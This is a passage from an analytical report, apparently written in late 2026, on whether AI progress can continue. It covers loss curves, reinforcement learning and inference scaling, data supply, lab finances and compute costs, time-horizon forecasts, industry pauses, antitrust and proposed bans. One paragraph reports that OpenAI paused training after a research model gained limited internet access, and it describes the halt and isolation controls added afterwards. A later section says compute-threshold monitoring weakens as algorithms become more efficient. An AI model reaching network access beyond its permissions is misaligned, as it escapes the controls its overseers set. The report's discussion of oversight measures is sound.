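If gw is right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the recent rate. Loss fell from 0.91 in early 2023 to 0.76 by late 2026, or about 0.04 a year. That is almost double the rate of the flat years and about a quarter of the rate since February. The catch-up would also end, because a company can use its accumulated computing power and ideas only once. Loss would then keep falling, but more slowly than in 2026.

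Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives this account some support. METR's researchers think that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the contrast may arise because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic would then have had little to catch up on, because it had not fallen behind its own trend. But if Anthropic's loss did fall faster, a recovery at OpenAI cannot fully explain the speedup at both companies, and AI's growing part in research could explain the rest. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights.

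The measurement could also be at fault. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model reads the same file in fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so its average loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Such a change could hide progress early in the series, but it would not produce a fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

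Because the test used company code, part of the acceleration could be a shift of emphasis towards programming. A model trained on a higher proportion of code will improve at code even if it improves at nothing else, and Raschka mentions this proportion as an unglamorous detail that could still bring gains. Such a shift would still matter a great deal to anyone worried about software vulnerabilities, but it would be weaker evidence of general progress.

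Capability indices offer a partial check. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching break in early 2026. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason. Models differ in how well they turn extra output into better answers, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model barely improves. OpenAI's gains may have come mainly from that skill in the flat years and more from pretraining in 2026, so the total rose steadily. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than METR's formal reports. If it is correct, the steep fall in loss in 2026 kept overall progress on its existing path rather than speeding it up.

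These comparisons can't show whether returns to compute have changed, because both companies plot loss against dates rather than compute. Reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 could take about three times the effective compute, if loss has no floor and the exponent is 0.15, or about 9,000 times, if the floor is 0.5 and the exponent is 0.05. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would show whether each tenfold increase in operations still lowers loss as much as it used to.

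According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Outside estimates had been much higher. If models improved this much with less compute than outsiders had assumed, better methods and data account for more of the improvement, and returns to the largest feasible training runs remain partly untested. The disclosure also weakens past estimates of how much capability a given amount of compute produces, because many of them relied on guesses about closed models.

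### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki contains the best public evidence that loss doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, according to Faisal, but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a minimum of capability without setting a maximum.

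Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without lowering its pretraining loss, because it trains a different skill. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a writer would put next, including errors. Reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the goal, and a model that checks its work, abandons a bad approach or runs a test before answering will succeed more often. Pachocki notes that written-out reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

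Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) measured the combined effect of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, two straight lines worked best, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on an unusual set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

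The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Reinforcement learning may therefore have produced rapid progress in those fields and much less in others. That would make it a poor substitute for pretraining in fields where answers are hard to check.

### Whether returns to reinforcement learning diminish

Part of the gain from reinforcement learning was probably available only once, because developers began with small amounts and scaled them up very quickly. If reinforcement learning rises from 1 percent of a training budget to 50 percent, its compute grows 50-fold on top of any growth in the budget. After that, its share can at most double, so its compute has to grow at about the same pace as the budget. A participant in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made this argument when the scale of reinforcement learning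 had nearly caught up with that of pretraining, and calculated that if the acceleration stopped soon, it would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) raised the same limit in November, estimating that the share was already very high and might be impossible to double again.

Reinforcement learning probably has diminishing returns too. A model learns most from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If it succeeds with probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. As models improve, they start to solve old tasks every time and stop learning from them, so developers have to build harder ones. Harder tasks also tend to be longer. An attempt with ten times as many steps takes roughly ten times as much compute, and the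 developer may still get only a single pass-or-fail result at the end.

So far the trend lines show no slowdown. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compared the best OpenAI and Anthropic models over time. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in a very similar way in late 2025. On this reading, each company has had a single speed-up, and the two may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times.

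If nostalgebraist is right, the industry's trend could look steadier than the trends of individual developers. OpenAI set the frontier after its speed-up and Anthropic took over after its own, so a forecaster looking only at the best model available could mistake two separate gains for one lasting increase in the pace of progress. A third speed-up would need a new source. Still, the steady rise after each break counts against the idea that reinforcement learning gave only a one-time jump. dprkay cautions against reading much into such straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train models in response to benchmarks, which may make the index rise more evenly than the underlying ability.

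### Returns to inference compute

Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on competition mathematics against the computing used for each answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that people often misread charts of this type. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the computing used, and a straight line shows steeply diminishing returns. If ten times the computing adds 10 percentage points, adding 30 points requires 1,000 times the computing.

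Repeated attempts at a problem have diminishing returns. If a model solves a problem in 10 percent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k. That is 65 percent for 10 attempts and 99 percent for 44, after which more attempts add almost nothing. Extra attempts also help only if someone can tell which answer is right. Software can be tested automatically, and an attack can be checked by whether it gets into a system. For a business plan or a diplomatic strategy, the developer would have many answers and no easy way to choose among them. Long reasoning is more efficient than repeated guessing because the model can build on its earlier steps, though it is similarly hard for the model to recognise when it has gone wrong.

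How much recent progress depends on rising inference costs is disputed. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues for the view in its title, and one of its readers proposes comparing how quickly the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles with how quickly the time horizon doubles. If the cost doubles every seven months and the horizon every four, the cost per hour of human work replaced is falling, and developers can sustain this progress for longer. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the gains will eventually become too expensive to use.

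Falling prices ease the limit. If prices keep falling 5-fold to 13-fold a year, the range Genewein and colleagues cite, an answer that needs ten times the usual spending today would cost the usual amount in about 11 to 17 months. Someone who can pay the higher price now gets the capability early, which is one reason the best results of a well-funded laboratory or attacker can exceed what most people see.

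Reinforcement learning and inference compute also depend on each other. Before o1, telling a model to think for longer brought modest gains, because models used the extra steps badly. Reinforcement learning taught them to use those steps well, which made additional inference compute more useful. METR's hypothesis about OpenAI's flat years relies on this kind of improvement. Models can keep improving this way while their loss and length of reasoning stay the same, so a developer that has exhausted the gains from longer reasoning may still gain from better reasoning.

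### The supply of data

The 2022 law from Hoffmann and colleagues gives the idea of a data wall an exact meaning. It can be written as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. If D stops growing, the last term stops shrinking. Even an infinitely large model would then have a loss of E + B/D^β. The authors' fitted value for β was about 0.28, so each doubling of the data shrinks the last term by about 18 percent, and the best balance between the two terms calls for roughly three times as much data whenever compute grows tenfold.

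Developers now use even more data than this balance requires. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that frontier models train on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla rule would suggest for models of their size. Smaller models are cheaper to run, both for customers and during reinforcement learning, which makes it worthwhile to train a small model for longer. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so at a fixed training budget, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters 100-fold means using ten times the data and a tenth of the parameters. Developers who do this to save on inference therefore reach the data limit sooner.

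Patel and Han also measured how much of the progress in pretraining came from data. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained many combinations, such as a 2019 design on 2025 data. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so a developer could get most of the benefit of new data with an old design. The early collections contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Later ones were drawn from the whole web, with trained classifiers to pick out the most useful pages.

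Together the two gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. That is well below the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate for algorithms over the past decade. One likely reason is that the experiment used small models. The largest were trained with 10^19 operations, and a model trained with 10^26 uses ten million times as many. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design makes very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, and an experiment on small models does not measure that benefit. Data quality may also matter less to a large model, which has the capacity to learn mediocre text along with the good. The ratio of 12 to 3.7 should therefore not be applied to frontier models.

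If better data has been the main source of efficiency, and developers have already collected and filtered most of the web, that source could run out and progress could still stall. Developers can filter more strictly, but then they have to repeat the remaining text many times. Patel and Han cite evidence that repeating text dozens of times gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. They conclude that if synthetic data brings only limited gains, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall. They did not test synthetic data and have no particular reason to think it will fail.

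OpenAI's loss figures offer indirect evidence on this point. Patel and Han consider it obvious that the leading companies use synthetic data widely, and OpenAI's loss on predicting code fell fastest in 2026, when the shortage of human text should have been more severe than ever. Whatever caused the fall, a lack of data was not yet limiting progress on predicting code. However, synthetic data works best for code, because developers can test code automatically. A data shortage, if it comes, will probably show first in subjects such as law, history or strategy, which OpenAI's published series does not measure.

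## Whether money, chips, power and political permission will last

Better data and larger models bring gains only while companies can pay for the computing they require. In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest spenders spent more than $210 billion on capital projects, mostly data centres and their equipment. How long they can continue depends on money from customers and lenders, the supply of chips and electricity, and whether voters and governments allow it.

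### How AI spending pays for more AI

The industry grows through a loop. Developers or cloud companies buy chips and data centres, which researchers use to build better models. Customers pay to use those models, and developers spend the revenue on even more computing power. Lenders and shareholders who expect further growth supply the rest of the money.

Suppose a developer earns $1.20 for every dollar it spends on compute and puts all of it into more compute. Its spending can then grow by 20 percent a round without outside money. It would need another $1.30 from investors for every dollar it spent to grow 2.5-fold, which is the yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for hardware investment over the past decade. If the investors left, its spending would still grow, but much more slowly. A developer that earned only 50 cents per dollar would then have to cut its spending.

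The loop can break at each step. Chips or power connections may arrive late, which delays the compute that the money was meant to buy. Compute may add less capability than it used to, or customers may not value the added capability. Competition can also push prices down so quickly that revenue stalls while usage grows. Lenders and shareholders can withdraw faster than any of this happens, although contracts already signed would keep some construction going for years.

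### What the largest firms are spending

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was 84 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from at least $640 billion in their January plans. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

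All four have indicated that they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would be a 1.4-fold rise from $730 billion, compared with about 1.7-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. Scaling laws relate capability to multiples of compute, so the slower growth rate matters more than the larger dollar total.

The firms used to pay for this out of profits, and they are now close to the limit of what profits can cover. The four firms' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Google's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly due to a European fine and a build-up of inventory, so it overstates the strain from data centres.

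A company with negative free cash flow has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. It can also lease buildings that someone else owns. Meta will fund 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will then pay to lease them, starting in 2028 and 2029. Such leases work much like debt, because the payments fall due whether or not the AI business does well. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion in future purchases of equipment, inventory and energy. It had another $152 billion in obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

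These commitments make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely, but they would make a downturn more painful. About 65 percent of Google's infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years. Track from overbuilt nineteenth-century railways was still usable decades later, but a firm that overbuilds now will have to replace most of what it bought within a few years or fall behind.

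### Whether customers are paying enough

The two leading independent developers have very different finances. The figures below are from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | almost 50 percent | about 47 percent |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109 percent | 15 percent |
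| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $567 million |

OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay and cautions that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

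OpenAI's revenue is also hard to forecast. It grew 18 percent in the second quarter, then jumped after new models and aggressive price cuts. By the end of September, its annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) was about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before, and that the gap added to talk of a bubble.

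Anthropic's results are the best evidence so far that frontier AI can pay for itself. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines the company's filing with US regulators before it sold shares to the public. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. The company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

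The filing also shows a first-half loss of $80 billion, but most of it is an accounting entry. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and these rose in value as the company did. The business itself generated about $3.45 billion in free cash flow. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that $34 billion of the company's $42 billion loss in 2025 was also an accounting charge. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts that year's operating loss at a little over $8 billion.

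The AI100 panel's conclusion that AI does not yet cover its costs therefore fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. But Anthropic has made large spending commitments based on its growth. Tully counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion in total, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that, or $441 billion. That $441 billion equals about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all of the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

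The contracts run for years, so whether Anthropic can pay for them from sales depends on how fast its revenue grows. If payments on the $630 billion were spread evenly over, for illustration, seven years, they would come to $90 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year. One more quarter of growth at the recent rate would bring in enough to cover the payments, but not salaries and other costs as well. If revenue stayed flat for a year, sales would not cover the payments. Growth has already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

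Some contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Such a clause protects the developer in a downturn by passing the risk to the data centre's owner.

Trouble at one developer could spread through its suppliers and lenders. Anthropic's spending on computing is revenue for Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which use it to justify their own construction. If a large developer failed to pay, its suppliers would lose a customer and lenders would become warier of the rest of the industry. High spending across the industry is therefore not independent evidence of demand from each company, since some of the same money appears as one company's spending and another's revenue.

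Investors were still willing to take the risk in November. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that trading began at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, or about 30 times its annualised revenue. Investors who pay that much are assuming years of rapid growth, which fits Floridi's description of a bubble. But the sale also left Anthropic with roughly $200 billion in cash, which it would keep even if its share price collapsed.

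### What a training run costs

Arguments that AI will become too expensive usually concern the cost of training ever larger models. They are weaker now that McCandlish has disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

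The number of operations gives a rough estimate of cost. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The table extends the calculation and adds the electricity needed to finish in 100 days, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of cooling and other equipment. Newer chips need less money and electricity for the same number of operations.

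| Operations | Rental cost | Average power over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million | 40 megawatts |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 400 megawatts |
| 10^28 | $14 billion | 4 gigawatts |

Anthropic's computing bill in the second quarter was $5.6 billion, enough for 40 runs of the first size, so a lack of money did not prevent the company from training a larger model. It presumably found better uses for its chips, such as running experiments and serving customers.

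A developer with Anthropic's cash could make a single training run a hundred times larger before it became hard to afford, so the cost of the final run does not limit the company today. Total spending could still limit it, because researchers find better algorithms by testing many ideas at considerable scale, and a company that had to cut its budget would also cut experiments.

But McCandlish's statement covers only "most" models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the largest training runs still matter for the most capable models, and the cheap runs mainly show how quickly smaller models can follow.

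### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to METR's measure of task length if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

growth rate of A = k·E^λ / A^β

- Y is the 50 percent time horizon.
- C is training compute, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments.
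- A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A·C is effective compute.
- λ sets how much extra experiments speed up research, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
- k is a constant.

The first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. In the second, experiments produce better algorithms. As efficiency (A) rises, the divisor A^β grows, so the same number of experiments yields a smaller percentage gain. Efficiency can keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute (E) keeps growing. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E.

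Whitfill and colleagues then use two observations. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon grew at a constant exponential rate, and so did compute. Within the model, both can hold only if F is a power law, with an exponent γ that stays the same as models improve. The result is:

growth rate of Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·growth rate of compute

One estimate puts γ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. Together, these imply that the time horizon's growth rate is about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute doubled every six months, the time horizon would double roughly every seven, close to the trend METR found. If compute grew at half that rate, the time horizon would double about every 14 months.

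This slowdown is more severe than in the simple calculation, where efficiency keeps improving even as hardware growth slows. Here, a chip shortage limits capability both by making training runs smaller and by reducing the number of experiments researchers can run to improve efficiency.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share nearly the same methods, so differences in their time horizons should come from compute. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and two families are a small sample. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the test as decisive.

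The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, which the press reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Returns to compute | Delay compared with the simple trend |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability | constant | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50 percent reliability | constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
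| One-month tasks at 80 percent reliability | constant | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability | diminishing | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed. The last row allows for the levelling off in the test data. Bending the curve slightly in this way moves the same milestone by five years, and the curve is based on few data points.

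Results from 2026 cannot yet confirm or refute these delays, because the projected slowdown is more than a year away. They do conflict with the derivation's assumption that METR's time horizon grows at a constant rate. Epoch AI finds that this growth sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, about when the first reasoning models appeared. If compute growth did not speed up as well, each increase in compute now goes with a larger gain in time horizon than before, and halving compute growth would leave time-horizon growth at 70 percent of the old trend instead of 50 percent.

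The model also treats experiments as the only input to better algorithms. If human researchers are added as an input, and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The analysis excludes by assumption the case in which AI systems do the research and need little extra compute. Outsiders have little evidence about that case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

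The model can be applied loosely to the spending of the four large firms. If computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, their purchases of compute grew about 2.6-fold a year from 2024 to 2026 and would grow 2.1-fold in 2027 if they spent $1 trillion. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate would fall by about a quarter. Under the model, a time horizon that used to double every seven months would then double every nine. This suggests that the spending slowdown now in prospect would be modest, though the estimate ignores any change in how firms divide their chips between research and customers.

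### Chips, construction and electricity

Money can buy compute only if someone can supply it. A supply limit may delay growth or cap it, and the two look alike for the first year or so. If every new data centre opens six months late, growth is set back six months but then continues at the same rate as before. Growth slows only if the delays keep getting longer. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI expected such a slowdown in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), because larger projects take longer to build.

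**Chips and memory.** Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside them. A new factory takes several years to build and equip. Suppliers are cautious about expanding because a factory that opens after a boom has ended can ruin its owner. Advance commitments on the scale of Google's $924 billion make expansion less risky. So in ordinary conditions, chip and memory shortages delay growth and raise prices for a few years without setting a lasting limit. But if a war or blockade closed Taiwan's factories, nobody could quickly replace the lost production, though existing chips would keep working.

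**Construction.** In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by about 3 percent, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Microsoft still wants the capacity, so this is only a delay. Data centres are quicker to build than chip factories or power stations. Chips and other equipment account for around 80 percent of a data centre's cost, so a developer can pay much more for faster building work without greatly raising the total.

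**Electricity.** A training run of 10^26 operations needs 40 megawatts, which many existing sites could supply. A run of 10^28 operations on the same chips would need 4 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. New grid connections can take years, and there may be no single site with that much power to spare. Developers can instead generate power next to the data centre, divide a run among several sites or wait for more efficient chips.

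They can also outbid almost anyone for electricity. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for the smallest run in the table costs about $8 million, roughly 6 percent of the $140 million rental price. If the price of power tripled, the run would cost only about 11 percent more. High prices alone will therefore not limit AI's use of electricity. The binding limits are the time it takes to build generators and power lines, and the public's willingness to let data centres take priority over homes and factories.

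In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI considered the combined limits of power, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. That is 2,000 times the figure McCandlish gave for most of this year's Claude models. The estimate is two years old and has wide error bars, but even if it is 100 times too high, physical supply would allow runs 20 times as large as those used for most of this year's Claude models.

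Total compute has much less room to grow, because experiments and customers already use most of the chips. Supply limits will probably first force developers to choose between serving more customers and doing more research.

### Pauses and shared limits

Developers can also choose to pause training, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, as a result, frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

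Together the pauses lasted about 25 days, and the earlier one covered only part of OpenAI's training. They did not visibly slow the company's progress, and by November it had an internal model ahead of everything it had released. The pauses still show that a leading company can stop its largest runs at short notice and resume them. Researchers can analyse results and write code while training is suspended, so a short pause delays progress by less time than it lasts, but this work could not make up for a year-long pause to the same extent.

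Longer restraint would need rivals to agree. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs adopt evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would need evidence of adequate safeguards before each step beyond a limit. Pachocki had already suggested common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan replied to him on 4 December that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. Anthropic also said it had discussed pacing with OpenAI, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

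Talks of this kind were hard to imagine a few years ago, but no limit is in force. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Any company that stops alone will lose customers to its competitors.

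The financing of AI makes voluntary restraint harder. Anthropic owes $441 billion for computing whether or not it trains anything, and it now has public shareholders. During a pause it could use that capacity to serve customers, and demand might well be strong enough to fill it. But a long pause would be very expensive for a company whose share price reflects expectations of rapid improvement. A shared limit would reduce this pressure, because customers could not leave for a better model.

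The choice of measure also affects how much a limit would slow progress. A METR researcher quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers a limit based on loss to one based on compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. McCandlish's disclosure supports that view. Most Claude models of 2026 could have appeared on schedule under a limit of 10^26 operations.

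An agreement between competitors to hold back a product can break competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until a court or regulator settles the matter, company lawyers have a reason to keep any commitment to slow down vague and unilateral.

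### Bans and local votes

A law would avoid the antitrust problem and bind companies that did not want to join. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

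The narrower bill might have a better chance, but it would be hard to enforce. AI already writes much of the code at leading labs, so legislators would have to decide how much help from AI makes a project illegal. Inspectors would also need to see inside the companies. Anthropic has offered to host evaluators from several organisations and give them the kind of access this would require, similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

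Opposition has had more success locally, where voters rejected nearly every data centre on the ballot in November. These votes tend to take place where residents are already angry, so the result overstates national opposition. Even so, any company that needs a council's permission has reason to worry. OpenAI responded by promising to build more, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Hears Voters' Overwhelming Rebuke To Data Centers, Vows to Build More of Them* (2026).

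When a local government rejects a data center, the developer usually builds it somewhere else. Training does not have to take place near customers, so the developer can look for a state or country that wants the tax revenue. If half of all applications fail, companies have to submit twice as many, which delays construction but does not reduce how much they can eventually build. Local votes would cap growth only if refusals spread to most places with enough land and power, or if they persuaded national politicians to act. The second seems more likely to matter, because a single federal law could limit construction across the whole country.

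### How far a halt would reach

A halt binds only the people who agree to it or are subject to it. While OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic continued. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, describes three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, that appear in charts Anthropic published. The November model is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released. A ban on releases would not have prevented any of the three, and outsiders who could check an agreement only by looking at products would not have found them.

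A halt across the United States would reach much further, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all have to obey it. It would also slow developers abroad, who learn from American research and train models on the outputs of American ones. But Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open-weight models and are some months behind the frontier, would have no legal duty to stop. They might take the lead, although they have less access to advanced chips. Other governments might welcome researchers and data centres that the United States turned away.

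The standard proposal for making a halt international has been to monitor large computing clusters, because chips are easier to count than ideas. One such plan would let developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them was monitored. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine monitoring. If 10^26 operations or fewer are enough to train a model near the frontier, far more clusters can do so. At the rental price used above, 29,000 chips running for 100 days would suffice.

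Most organisations with 29,000 chips could not train such a model today, because they lack Anthropic's methods and data. That protection weakens as methods spread and efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, a run that needs 10^26 operations now will need about 4 × 10^24 in three years, or roughly 1,100 chips for the same 100 days. According to IT之家, Anthropic has asked since June for regulation to start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level it supported earlier, but that run would still fall below the threshold.

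## Whether AI-run research could offset slower growth in computing

If money, chips or political permission ran short, developers would need better methods to keep progress going, and AI systems now help find them. According to the decade averages in *From AGI to ASI*, effective compute grew 11.25-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of three. If spending on hardware stopped rising and only the chips improved, algorithms would have to become 7.5 times as efficient each year to keep the old pace, which is 1.8 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. If physical compute stopped growing altogether, algorithms would have to improve 2.2 times as fast on the same scale.

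A speed-up of that size may already be happening at one company. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, and the company has kept most of the evidence secret.

### The feedback loop and its brakes

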